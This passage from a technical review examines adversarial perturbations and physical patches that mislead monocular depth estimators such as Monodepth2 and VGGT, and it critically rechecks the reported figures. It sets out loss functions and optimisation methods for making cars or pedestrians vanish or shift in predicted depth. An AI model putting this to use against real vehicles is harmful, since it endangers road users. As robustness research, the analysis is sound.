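Mathew and colleagues focused instead on universal perturbations. They trained a small generator network on more than 45,000 KITTI frames to turn random noise into one fixed pattern. For comparison, they trained a second version that takes each photograph as input and produces a pattern for it.

Their loss, which they call deep feature annihilation, uses the activations inside the depth estimator, meaning the intermediate values that its layers compute. At each layer they multiply the activations for the clean image by those for the attacked image, element by element, and call the product F. The generator then learns to minimise

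loss = sum over layers of w · log(1 + variance of F)

where w is a weight they found by trial. They include every convolutional layer except the first few in the encoder.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three activations for the clean image, 1, 1 and 8. Without an attack, F is 1, 1 and 64, with a variance of 882. If the attack changes the activations to 8, 8 and 1, F becomes 8, 8 and 8, and the variance falls to zero. The loss therefore rewards patterns that weaken strong activations and strengthen weak ones. Mathew and colleagues saw this inversion when they visualised the layers, and argue that it leaves the decoder with little useful information. The loss has no term for distance, so it cannot steer the depth map towards a chosen error.

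They tested the patterns on KITTI with full access to six self-supervised networks. The table gives the percentage rise in RMSE:

| Network | Universal, 0.01 | Universal, 0.05 | Universal, 0.1 | Per image, 0.05 | FGSM, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 2 | 35 | 65 | 70 | 11 |
| DDVO | 3 | 100 | 234 | 144 | 14 |
| B2F | 3 | 31 | 99 | 98 | 16 |
| SCSFM | 1 | 25 | 89 | 79 | 7 |
| Monodepth | 1 | 31 | 133 | 71 | 15 |
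| Monodepth2 | 2 | 101 | 176 | 171 | 26 |

(For SFM at 0.1 the paper prints 75 per cent, but its RMSE values of 6.17 and 10.17 m give 65.)

The universal perturbation did little at 0.01 and a great deal at 0.05, which looks like a sudden collapse. Part of this comes from the way RMSE combines errors. If the attack's errors are unrelated to the network's own, their squares add, so the attack's share is

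√(attacked RMSE² − clean RMSE²)

For SFM this gives 1.1 m at a budget of 0.01 and 5.5 m at 0.05, an increase in proportion to the budget, as the linear formula predicts. For Monodepth2 the increase is steeper, from 0.9 to 8.5 m. At the smallest budget, the network's own error of about 5 m hides most of the attack's effect.

Zhang and colleagues also trained universal perturbations on 17,913 KITTI images. With momentum, a budget of 0.063 and a loss on the depth output alone, these raised the RMSE of three of their networks by 70 to 74 per cent. When the attack also targeted a segmentation network, the rise was 94 to 134 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second task supplies complementary information. But with the plain iterative method, adding that task weakened the attack on all three networks, so the benefit depends on the search method. Even the strongest universal pattern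 did much less damage than the twenty-step attacks on individual images.

### Is it enough to attack the output?

Mathew and colleagues argue that depth estimators are hard to attack through the output alone, and report that such attacks had no drastic effect in their experiments. In the table, FGSM at 0.05 raised RMSE by 7 to 26 per cent, far less than their own perturbations did. But the comparison changes the amount of optimisation as well as the loss, because FGSM takes a single step, whereas they trained their generator over thousands of images.

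Results from attacks with more steps contradict the claim. Wong and colleagues used only the output, and at a budget of 0.02 they controlled the scale of Monodepth2's depth map to within half a per cent. They also rescaled the predictions of the original Monodepth, one of the six networks in Mathew and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues kept the output loss and changed only the search method, which raised the error from about three times its clean value to as much as ten times.

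Some of Mathew and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. At a budget of 0.01, FGSM raised Monodepth2's RMSE by 12 per cent, while their feature attack on individual images raised it by only 3 per cent.

The feature loss may still have an advantage for universal perturbations. The two groups' universal results are similar in size, but the groups used different networks and budgets, so finding out would require an experiment that changes only the loss.

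### How visible are these perturbations?

Mathew and colleagues describe their perturbations as invisible to the naked eye at budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. Wong and colleagues tested a budget of 0.02 by showing 28 participants 40 pairs of images and asking whether the two images in each pair were the same. Half of the pairs contained a perturbed image. On average, participants identified one of the 20 perturbed images, which is good evidence that a change of 0.02 is hard to see, but not that a change of 0.05 or 0.1 is.

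The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels, provides a rough check. A lower PSNR means stronger noise. If a perturbation changes every value by the full budget ε, its PSNR is −20 · log₁₀(ε), which is 40 dB at ε = 0.01, 34 dB at 0.02, 26 dB at 0.05 and 20 dB at 0.1.

In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with perturbations that gave a PSNR of about 20 dB, then raised it to 29.8 dB by adding a penalty to make the changes invisible. By that standard, a full-strength perturbation at 0.1 is noticeable, and one at 0.05 might be. PSNR is a crude guide to visibility, since busy texture can hide noise.

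This weakens the claim that invisible universal perturbations cause drastic errors. Mathew and colleagues' universal pattern raised RMSE by no more than 3 per cent at 0.01, where it is most likely to be invisible. The evidence that invisible changes cause damage is much stronger for perturbations computed for a single image, because Wong and colleagues achieved their rescaling at the same budget they tested on people.

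### Perturbations on newer networks

These 2020 experiments all used convolutional networks. Their error figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the attack methods have changed little. *Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports that ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels raised RMSE by about 60 per cent for depth estimators built on DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer.

Song and colleagues attacked VGGT, a transformer that takes one or more images and predicts depth maps, camera positions and a cloud of 3D points in a single pass. With full access to the network, they minimised a loss equal to the average distance of the predicted points from the origin, which made the cloud collapse towards a single point. This is another successful attack whose loss uses only the network's output.

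They measured the damage as the Chamfer distance between the clean and the attacked point cloud, which is based on how far each point in one cloud is from its nearest neighbour in the other. These are the results when VGGT received a single photograph from COCO or ImageNet, two large collections of everyday images:

| Perturbation | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.534 | 0.505 |
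| Universal | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| Iterative, 10 steps | 1.361 | 1.349 |
| Iterative, 20 steps | 1.535 | 1.584 |
| Song and colleagues' generator | 1.566 | 1.611 |

The universal perturbation was barely more effective than random noise. Song and colleagues conclude that one fixed pattern cannot adapt to the variety of scenes. They may be right, but they tested only one way of computing universal perturbations, a 2017 method designed for classifiers. A better method might find a stronger pattern for VGGT too, given how much the search method mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

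They also call the effect of random noise negligible, although the noise produces about a third of the Chamfer distance that the twenty-step attack does. This roughly threefold difference is far smaller than the factor of 607 in the linear example. One likely reason is that the distance can hardly grow further once the cloud has collapsed to a point.

The depth maps also got worse, even though the loss did not include them. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shared backbone, the part of the network that supplies features for all of its outputs. They show the damage in a figure but don't report a depth error, so their result can't be compared with the RMSE values from 2020.

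The generator is the more important advance. Like Mathew and colleagues' per-image version, it produces a perturbation for a new photograph in a single pass. This takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the number of images, whereas the iterative attack takes 25 to 200 seconds. In 2020, Wong and colleagues said their perturbations posed no practical danger because the search was slow and the perturbations did not transfer between networks. Speed is now much less of an obstacle, at least for VGGT. An attacker would still need the network's weights to train the generator and a way to alter each recorded frame.

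## Which parts of the image does the network use to judge distance?

An attacker can compute a perturbation from the network's weights without knowing what the network has learned about roads or rooms. Several groups have studied what networks learn about such scenes separately from attacks, mostly by making visible edits to photographs and recording how the depth map changes. Their results help explain why some false depth maps are easy to produce and others almost impossible.

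### Position or size?

A photograph of a flat road offers two simple cues to an object's distance. One is the apparent size of a familiar object, as in the pinhole formula Z = f · H / h. The other is the point where the object touches the ground:

Z = f · Y / (y − y₀)

Y is the camera's height above the road, y is the pixel row where the object meets the ground, and y₀ is the row of the horizon, counting rows downwards. With f = 720 and a camera 1.65 m above the road, a car 20 m away touches the road 59 pixels below the horizon, and a car 40 m away touches it 30 pixels below. This cue also works for unfamiliar objects, but it requires a flat road and a known camera height and tilt.

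In an ordinary photograph, an object's position and size indicate the same distance, so good accuracy on a test set doesn't show which cue a network uses. To separate the two, van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images, at one to three times their original distance (*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, 2019). In one set of images, both position and size changed with distance, as they would in reality. In another, only the position changed, and in a third, only the size. They tested four networks, including the original Monodepth.

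When an object's position in the image and its apparent size both changed, three of the four networks estimated its distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still gave roughly the right distance, although Monodepth's estimates scattered more. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels on the same pixel row. This is surprising because KITTI contains few kinds of object and its cars are all of similar size, so apparent size would have been a reliable cue.

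A network that depends on position must also locate the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images up to 30 pixels higher or lower, which imitates tilting the camera by two to three degrees, and measured how far the horizon moved in the depth map. It moved too little in all four networks. In a first version of the paper, they reported that Monodepth's horizon moved 0.71 pixels for each pixel of true shift. At that rate, a 30-pixel shift would put the horizon off by about 9 pixels, and the formula would place a car that is 40 m away at either 31 or 57 m, depending on the direction of the shift. That calculation is only an illustration, but the predicted distances of real obstacles did change with the crop.

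### The dark edge under a car

A contact point with the road is not always enough for Monodepth to detect an object. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Both appeared once the images had a black shadow under them, although the depth map showed the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

Removing the middle of a car made little difference to Monodepth's depth map. Removing the car's bottom edge left two thin upright objects where the sides had been. In a more systematic test over 60 background images, van Dijk and de Croon varied the brightness and thickness of that edge. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave a distance estimate within 10 per cent of the estimate for a realistic car. A white edge failed, despite having a similar contrast with the road. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath,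 and Monodepth had apparently learned to detect obstacles by that shadow.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* named colour, vertical position and shadows as likely cues. Tests on Monodepth support position and shadows but not colour. Converting the images to greyscale raised AbsRel only from 0.124 to 0.130. Painting every object in the flat average colour of its class, which also removes texture, raised it to 0.244.

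A few rows of pixels can therefore determine whether an obstacle appears in the depth map. This is relevant to patch design, since a patch can contain any pattern. It is weaker evidence about invisible perturbations, because a perturbation budget of 0.02 is far too small to add a shadow.

### How few pixels are enough?

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, asked how much of an image they could blank out before the depth map changed. They trained a second network to produce a mask for each photograph by minimising

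loss = difference between the two depth maps + λ · (mean value of the mask)

where a larger λ forces the mask to keep fewer pixels. These are the results for a convolutional network on NYUv2:

| Pixels kept | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.555 |
| 92.0% | 0.568 |
| 74.6% | 0.617 |
| 58.9% | 0.668 |
| 42.5% | 0.733 |
| 36.1% | 0.758 |
| 21.5% | 0.882 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of pixels gives similar accuracy to the whole image, which somewhat overstates their results. When the mask keeps 36 per cent of the pixels, the setting they chose for further analysis, the error is 37 per cent higher. The error is nearly unchanged only when the mask keeps 92 per cent. However, some of the added error may come from the blank areas themselves and not from the missing information, because the training data contains no photographs full of blank areas.

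The masks include some edges and omit others, largely regardless of how strong the edges are. For example, they include a faint line between a bed and the floor but omit a strong edge along the bottom of a cabinet. In a KITTI scene, the mask includes the guard rail but not the white line on the road. It also includes the interiors of small objects. In all the KITTI images, the masks strongly highlight the area around the vanishing point, where the parallel lines of the road converge.

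Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network relies on the area around the vanishing point. The area helps to fix the geometry of the scene, and distant points produce the largest errors in metres, so training gives them more weight. If the network uses this area to locate the horizon, an attacker who altered it could shift the predicted distance of everything on the road, but the masks alone can't confirm this. *Explaining Monocular Depth Estimation* points out that they show how much a pixel matters but not how the depth map changes with it. For the same reason, the masks can't confirm Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the network recognises small objects and infers distance from their size. Van Dijk and de Croon's tests are evidence against this, at least for cars on a road.

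### Moving and removing single objects

Wong and colleagues first used their targeted perturbations to rescale whole scenes. They then tried to move only one category of object in Monodepth2's depth map by 5 or 10 per cent while leaving everything else in place, which was harder than rescaling the whole scene. For vehicles and vegetation, the results were about 0.5 per cent off the 5 per cent targets and 1 per cent off the 10 per cent targets. For people and traffic signs, the errors were about 3 and 6 per cent.

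If those averages cover only the category's own pixels, an attack with no effect would leave an error of 9 per cent against the target of "10 per cent farther". An error of 6 per cent would then mean that the attack moved people only about a third of the intended distance. Wong and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to the network's use of context, since changing one region also affects its neighbours. They don't explain why people are harder to move than trees. One possible reason is that people and signs are small and thin, so most of their pixels lie close to background whose predicted distance must not change.

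The group also removed individual pedestrians and cyclists from the predicted depth map. Their target map filled the person's outline with depths interpolated from its border, so that the road or wall behind appeared to continue. When the attack could change the whole image, it removed people completely in the examples shown. Most of the change fell on the person, and some on the surroundings.

They then restricted where the perturbation could go. Changes confined to the person's own pixels removed some people completely and left parts of others. Changes confined to the rest of the image removed only parts of the person. These results support the claim that altering the surroundings can erase part of a person, which is weaker than the possibility the paper raises that an altered billboard could make a car vanish. The results are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

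Other perturbations moved objects in the depth map. One shifted a cyclist sideways by about 8 per cent of the image, into the path of the car carrying the camera. Another raised a vehicle by about 42 per cent, so that it appeared in mid-air.

### Road below, sky above

The flying car result is odd because the same group mostly failed to turn whole KITTI depth maps upside down. In KITTI, the camera is always at the same height on a car and points along a road, so low pixel rows nearly always show something near. A network can therefore reduce its training error by linking depth to the row. Wong and colleagues' test with upside-down photographs is the most direct evidence that Monodepth2 learned this link, because the test involved no attack.

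Indoor scenes have a less regular layout, since a ceiling or a cupboard near the top of the picture can be as close as the floor. Wong and colleagues think this is why vertical flips were easier than horizontal ones for VNL, their indoor network. They add that streets look roughly alike on both sides but rooms usually don't, so a mirrored room differs more from the original.

That argument makes the failed vertical flips harder to interpret. Flipping a street scene means swapping road a few metres away with buildings and sky tens of metres away, while in a room the depths may differ only by a factor of two or three. The outdoor flip would therefore be harder even for a network with no bias. The two networks also differed in design and training. A cleaner test would be to train two networks of the same design, one on KITTI and the other on KITTI with half the images upside down, and then attack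 both. Until someone does that, the upside-down photographs are better evidence of dataset bias than the failed attacks.

### Learned cues or general sensitivity?

The attacks may work because the network depends on a few features that happen to be reliable in its training data, such as the dark edge under a car, so an attacker needs to change only those. Alternatively, any deep network with hundreds of thousands of inputs may be sensitive to small coordinated changes, whatever it has learned. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since more varied training data might fix the first problem but not the second.

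The pasted cars, the shadow under the fridge and the upside-down photographs all support the first explanation, but none of them involves a small perturbation. The best link between these tests and small perturbations is where the perturbations fall. When Wong and colleagues used perturbations to rescale the predicted distances of whole scenes, the changes were concentrated along object boundaries and on the road, and they concluded that the network relies heavily on edges to determine scale. Van Dijk and de Croon's tests would also lead one to expect changes in those places.

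The sensitivity explanation has stronger support for invisible changes. The same kind of attack works on image classifiers, which don't need a horizon. The car in mid-air has no contact with the ground, so the perturbation must have overridden the position cue instead of exploiting it. The masks in Hu and colleagues' study are also relevant. Hu and colleagues used a second network to produce them because optimising a mask directly through a depth estimator gave noisy patterns, and earlier work had found that such optimisation can produce effects like adversarial examples.

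All four networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested relied on vertical position. If perturbations worked by faking a cue that many networks share, one computed for Monodepth should also mislead Monodepth2 or PackNet, a third self-supervised network. Wong and colleagues' perturbations generally did not, which suggests that they work in some other way. This argument assumes that Monodepth2 and PackNet use the same cue as Monodepth, which is likely because they learned from similar driving images, but van Dijk and de Croon tested neither.

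The effect of changes outside a person's outline is consistent with two explanations. The network may use the surroundings to work out what is in front of the camera, or it may have small gradients across the image that an attacker can add up. The network's sensitivity to small changes probably makes invisible attacks possible, and the cues it has learned influence which false scenes an attacker can produce.

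### Do newer networks use the same cues?

Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether their results came from uniform training data or from the use of convolutional networks. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023) repeated their tests on a version of DPT, a transformer-based estimator. DPT still relied on the ground contact point, but less than Monodepth did. Like Monodepth, it could not judge distance from size alone, though size made its estimates more accurate when combined with position. DPT also coped better with camera tilt and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow. According to the article, DPT had been trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras before it was trained on KITTI, so the improvement may not be due to the transformer.

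Networks can judge distance from relative size when it is the only cue. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) tested this with artificial scenes. Three variants of MiDaS, which also learned from mixed datasets, did best, with an average δ1 of 0.85. This is consistent with the pasted-car results, because size competed with position in those images.

For foundation models the evidence is less direct. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 large vision models, including Depth Anything V2. Each model was frozen, and a small extra network, called a probe, was trained on its internal features to solve tasks tied to six cues, such as finding the horizon or deciding which of two objects is larger in reality. Depth Anything V2 ranked first overall, but no model did consistently well on all six. A probe's success shows that the features contain the information,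 but not that the predicted depth depends on it. A network could encode an object's size and still estimate its distance from its vertical position in the image.

Training data may again partly explain the better scores. The supplement to *DepthCues* reports a moderate correlation between a model's average score and the size of its pretraining dataset, excluding three models trained partly on text, but notes that the models also differed in training objective, architecture and type of data. Liu and colleagues likewise say that older estimators learned the biases of single datasets and that mixed training data helped make foundation models more robust.

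More data has not removed the position shortcut from every model. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images instead of producing depth maps. Many used vertical position as a shortcut for depth. Some also used size, and these did worse when the farther of two objects was the larger one.

A more accurate estimator may not use cues as people do. In the examples in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025), high-accuracy estimators often made a different pattern of errors on KITTI than people did. Repeating the pasted-car test on Depth Anything V3 or MoGe-2 would be more informative and fairly easy, but nobody seems to have published an attempt. The older findings therefore hold in a weaker form for DPT, and whether they hold for the current foundation models remains an open question.

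## How does a small patch change depth outside its own borders?

A small patch can change the estimated depth of areas whose pixels it leaves untouched, because a depth estimator computes each distance from a wide area of the photograph. Researchers disagree about how far the damage reaches. Some describe patches that affect little more than their own surface, and others describe patches that make a whole car disappear. Most of the disagreement comes from what each group optimised its patch to do and where it measured the result.

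### One pattern for many photographs

Like a universal perturbation, a patch has to work on many images, and it also has to work at many positions and sizes. The attacker looks for the pattern P that minimises

average over images I and placements θ of loss(f(I with P pasted in at θ))

A placement θ specifies the patch's position, rotation and size in the image, and often its brightness and contrast. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, a program pastes the current pattern into some training images at random placements and runs the depth estimator. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern's pixels and adjusts them slightly, keeping the network's weights fixed.

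Averaging over placements makes the patch weaker on any one photograph. If a detail of the pattern raises the error in one image and lowers it equally in another, the two gradients cancel, so the search does not favor that detail.

A patch is a visible object in the scene, so the attacker limits its area rather than the size of the pixel changes. The total change can be smaller than that of a faint perturbation across the whole image. Monodepth2's input has 368,640 colour values, so a perturbation of 0.02 on all of them adds up to about 7,400. A patch that changes 1 per cent of the values by 0.5 on average adds up to about 1,800, a quarter as much. But a patch can contain dark edges and strong textures, which a perturbation of 0.02 cannot produce. Its pixel changes are also far too large for the linear formula for small perturbations to be reliable.

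### How the effect travels through a network

A value's receptive field in a convolutional network is the area of the photograph that can influence it. Each layer typically computes its values from windows of 3 by 3 cells in the layer before, so the receptive field grows with every layer. It grows faster after downsampling, because one step on a coarse grid spans many pixels of the photograph. The version of Monodepth2 in most patch studies uses a ResNet-18 encoder, and adding up the encoder's layers gives a final receptive field of 435 by 435 pixels. The input is 640 by 192 pixels, so a value in the encoder's last layer can depend on the full height of the image and about two thirds of its width.

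Pixels in the receptive field influence the output very unevenly. In a one-dimensional stack of ten layers, each with a window three pixels wide, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide. The middle pixel is connected to the output by 8,953 paths, while each of the two outermost pixels has only one. A patch at the edge of the receptive field therefore has very little effect unless the weights along its few paths are unusually large.

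Downsampling also spreads the damage beyond the patch. Monodepth2's coarsest grid has 20 by 6 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A patch covering 1 per cent of the image is about 35 pixels wide, so it usually overlaps four cells. One 3-by-3 convolution in the decoder then spreads its effect to 16 of the 120 cells, or 13 per cent of the depth map.

The skip connections probably limit the patch's effect outside its borders. They give the decoder the encoder's finer grids, which have small receptive fields. Away from the patch, these grids still contain the correct edges and textures. Near the patch, the skip connections pass its pattern to the decoder almost directly.

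In a vision transformer, distance within the image matters much less. For each tile, an attention layer computes a score for every tile in the image and averages their contents, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its score. An image of 640 by 192 pixels has 480 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. If all the scores are equal, each tile supplies 0.2 per cent of the average. If one tile's score is 6 higher than the others, it supplies 46 per cent. A patch that received such scores could influence the whole depth map within one layer. The patch tests on transformers report depth errors but not attention weights, so they don't show whether this happens.

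### How far do Mathew and colleagues' patches reach?

Mathew and colleagues optimised square patches with the same feature loss they used for perturbations. That loss covers the activations for the whole image, so damage anywhere in the image counts towards it. They computed separate patches for each of their six self-supervised networks and pasted them into KITTI images. The table gives the RMSE in metres for each patch width in pixels. The last column is a calculation explained below.

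| Network | Clean | 50 | 60 | 72 | 100 | Error inside the patch if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 6.17 | 6.62 | 7.84 | 8.81 | 9.27 | 33–60 |
| DDVO | 5.51 | 5.96 | 6.35 | 6.95 | 7.60 | 31–40 |
| B2F | 5.16 | 5.55 | 5.72 | 6.11 | 6.60 | 28–31 |
| SCSFM | 5.23 | 6.40 | 6.76 | 7.16 | 8.03 | 42–50 |
| Monodepth | 5.20 | 5.77 | 6.06 | 6.23 | 7.12 | 33–35 |
| Monodepth2 | 4.91 | 5.31 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 6.17 | 24–28 |

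These patches cover about 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of the image. They raised RMSE by 8 to 23, 11 to 30, 13 to 43 and 26 to 54 per cent respectively, according to the paper's percentages. Monodepth2's error rose least with the two largest patches, although the universal perturbation with a budget of 0.05 had doubled it.

The paper claims that the damage "extends significantly beyond the region of the patch". Its evidence is a set of example images, because an RMSE over the whole photograph doesn't show where the errors are. But the table allows a rough check. If nothing outside the patch had changed, all of the added squared error would have to come from the patch's own pixels, and the root mean square error there would be about

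√((attacked RMSE² − clean RMSE²) / share of the image covered)

For Monodepth2 this gives 24 to 28 m, depending on the size of the patch. An error that large is quite possible inside a patch, for instance if the network predicts 40 m for a piece of road that is 15 m away. The averages for Monodepth2 are therefore compatible with no damage outside the patch.

The result also hardly varies with patch size for B2F, Monodepth and Monodepth2. Their added squared error grew roughly in proportion to the patch's area, as it would if the patches mainly affected their own pixels. The same pattern would appear if each patch also damaged depth in a surrounding zone that grew with the patch, so this doesn't prove that the effect was local.

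For SFM, by contrast, if all the damage lay inside the 72-pixel-wide patch, the error there would have to be about 60 m. KITTI evaluations usually cut depths off at 80 m, so nearly the whole patch would have to appear at the far limit. It is more likely that some of the damage lay outside. This calculation assumes that the reference depths are spread evenly over the image, but LiDAR points are not. Recomputing the RMSE without the patch's pixels would show directly whether the error also increased outside the patch.

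The design of the network may explain part of the difference. Mathew and colleagues cite earlier work on optical flow, which estimates motion between two frames. In that work, patches disturbed the estimates beyond their own borders in some networks, and encoder-decoder designs were more sensitive than designs based on an image pyramid.

### A patch optimised to change only itself

Yamanaka and colleagues gave their patch a narrower task in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020). Wherever the patch appears, the network should predict one chosen depth for its surface, either 3 m or 150 m, regardless of the real distance. The loss is the sum of

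|chosen depth − predicted depth|

over the patch's own pixels. Depth elsewhere does not enter the loss, so the search gains nothing by changing it.

Yamanaka and colleagues tested two convolutional networks trained on KITTI. The first, by Guo and colleagues, learned from the output of a stereo network, and the patches moved its predictions to the chosen depths in the examples shown. The second, by Lee and colleagues, learned from measured depth and has a more complex design. The patches had a limited effect on it, and patches optimised for both networks at once had even less. When printed, the 150 m patch had almost no effect on Lee's network near the bottom of the image but came closer to producing its target depth near the top. Yamanaka and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on vertical position. This explanation agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's pasted-car tests on other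 networks.

In both networks, the errors stayed around the patch. To find out why, Yamanaka and colleagues mapped the regions a patch could affect in Guo's network. For each output pixel, they added up the gradients of its depth with respect to every colour value in the patch region and took the absolute value of the sum. The map matched the region where the depth actually changed.

This map understates how much a patterned patch can change depth, because it in effect shows the response to brightening the whole region evenly. Suppose two colour values in the patch region have gradients of +0.003 and −0.003. These add up to zero, so the map shows no effect, but raising the first value by 1 and lowering the second by 1 would change the depth by 0.006 according to the linear formula. Adding up the absolute values of the gradients instead would show the largest possible first-order effect, which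 could extend farther from the patch.

A second visualisation shows which parts of the image the network uses to predict depth inside the patch region. It multiplies each activation in the encoder by the gradient of the predicted depth with respect to that activation. In the example shown, the network drew on a wide area around the region when the image was unaltered, but concentrated on the patch itself when the patch was present. This helps explain how the patch overrides the context that would normally reveal its distance. The visualisation doesn't show how much the patch affects depth elsewhere.

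*SAAM* also optimised its patches for their own surface, in indoor scenes from NYUv2. The patches start from a natural picture, such as a painting, and may depart from it only by a limited amount, so that people don't notice them. The test covered two convolutional networks, DiverseDepth and Monodepth2, and two transformer-based ones, MIMDepth and GLPDepth. These are the results for an untargeted patch covering 1 per cent of the image, with the mean change in the units of the paper's depth-error score:

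| Network | Mean change | Share of pixels affected |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseDepth | 0.58 | 99% |
| Monodepth2 | 0.56 | 98% |
| MIMDepth | 0.42 | 97% |
| GLPDepth | 0.44 | 98% |

A patch of random noise scored only 0.01 and affected no pixels, so the changes come from the pattern and not merely from covering part of the scene. But the "99% ratio of the affected region" in the abstract counts only pixels inside the patch, so it doesn't measure whether depth changed elsewhere. The paper also shows objects blending into their background, but only as examples.

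### Making the whole object disappear

In *APARATE*, Guesmi and colleagues changed the loss so that it rewards a wider effect. They used an object detector to find cars and people in the training images, pasted the patch at the centre of each one, and divided the detector's box into two parts. The first part of the loss, L₁, is the difference between predicted and target depth on the patch's pixels, and the second, L₂, is the same difference on the rest of the box. They then minimised

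L₁² + L₂

According to the paper, squaring L₁ slows progress on the patch's own pixels and prioritizes the other pixels. This holds only for errors below 0.5, where the slope of x², which is 2x, is less than the slope of x, which is 1.

The three networks tested, Monodepth2, Depthhints and Manydepth, each have a ResNet-18 encoder and a decoder with skip connections. For near objects, disparity changed by more than a tenth of its range at 98 to 99 per cent of the pixels in the box. Most of those pixels lay outside the patch, which covered only part of the box. The smallest of the three patch sizes still changed 95 to 97 per cent of the pixels by that much, although the mean change on Monodepth2 was 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the largest.

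A detector's box usually contains some road and background around the object, so if 99 per cent of the box changed, the effect must have reached slightly beyond the object's outline. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of objects that simply vanish, because the background should then have kept its depth.

*SSAP* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same loss and added the transformer-based MIMDepth. For MIMDepth, the mean change was 0.59, and again 99 per cent of the box was affected. The figures for the three convolutional networks are identical to those for near objects in *APARATE*, so the two papers provide only one set of evidence for those networks. The transformer result doesn't show whether attention spreads the damage farther, because the affected share is measured only inside the box and can barely rise above 99 per cent.

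*SSAP* reports a mean squared change of 0.49 on Monodepth2, but this is probably an average over the box, so it doesn't show damage beyond it. The paper defines the figure as an average over all pixels. No pixel can change by more than 1 on this scale, so the patch would have had to alter at least 49 per cent of the image, far more than the paper claims. An average over the box fits better. The mean change there is 0.55, so the mean squared change must lie between 0.30 (0.55 squared) and 0.55, as 0.49 does.

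### Which part of the loss produces the wider effect?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, changed the loss again. They optimised the patch's shape and position along with its pattern, and replaced the outer part of the loss by its exponential:

L₁² + exp(L₂)

The slope of eˣ exceeds 2x for every x, so pixels outside the patch keep priority at any error size, which corrects the weakness in the earlier loss. Zhao and colleagues also counted pixels inside the car's outline rather than inside a box, which makes the share easier to interpret.

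The paper's main tests used Monodepth2 and a patch with a ninth of the car's area. The estimated depth changed for about 98 per cent of the car's pixels, so at least 87 per cent of the car's pixels were affected despite being outside the patch. The mean depth error was 19 m. In the paper's illustration, the car's estimated depth without the patch is 6.8 m.

Both groups tested what happens when the loss covers only one of the two regions, and their results conflict:

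| Loss covers | Share of the box affected, Guesmi and colleagues | Share of the car affected, Zhao and colleagues | Depth error, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| patch only | 53% | 95% | 7.3 m |
| rest of the object only | 36% | 98% | 17.7 m |
| both | 99% | 98% | 19.2 m |

In the results of Zhao and colleagues, the outer part of the loss accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect, as expected of a term that rewards changes outside the patch. The results of Guesmi and colleagues are harder to explain. Their outer part alone produces the weakest patch, and adding the inner part, L₁, makes it by far the strongest, raising the affected share from 36 to 99 per cent. *SSAP* defines L₁ as an average over the whole image, which is then squared. If the patches cover 1 per cent of the image and every pixel under them has the largest possible error of 1, L₁ is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001.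 A term that small shouldn't have such a large effect, so the program may have computed something different from the printed formula.

Their percentages also need some care, because a pixel counts as affected if its value changes by 0.01, a tenth of the threshold in *SSAP*. This low threshold is why a loss confined to the patch could affect 95 per cent of the car with less than half the depth error. The printed formula also compares the attacked depth with the target instead of the clean depth, which would count the pixels where the attack failed. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the formula is presumably a misprint.

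The patch's shape affected the error much less than the loss function did. When the patch was meant to make the car look farther away, quadrilateral, rectangular and circular patches all gave errors of about 19 m. A rectangle with a fixed shape and position gave 16.5 m. Optimising a pattern for the whole car and then selecting part of it gave only 2.9 m. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the pattern and the shape cut from it, which suggests that the parts of a pattern depend on one another and that a fragment loses most of the effect.

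Zhao and colleagues also compared earlier patches on Monodepth2:

| Patch | Share of the car affected | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| *APARATE* | 96% | 16.7 m |
| Cheng and colleagues | 83% | 7.2 m |
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 44% | 1.5 m |

They computed the *APARATE* patch themselves from the published settings, which provides useful independent support for its wide effect. The comparison with Yamanaka and colleagues is less fair, because it reused patches that Yamanaka's group had optimised for the networks of Guo and Lee. These patches were tested on Monodepth2, a network they were not designed for, and they were not designed to affect a whole car.

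In Zheng and colleagues' earlier rerun, however, the *APARATE* pattern affected only 27 per cent of the pixels on their simulated cars. The wide effect evidently depends on how the patch sits on the car and on what counts as a change.

### Beyond the object

These results give good evidence that a patch can change the predicted depth of the object it is attached to, well outside the patch's borders. They give much less evidence about the rest of the scene. Zhao and colleagues wanted to leave the surroundings undisturbed, but their loss has no term for the surroundings and all their metrics cover only the car.

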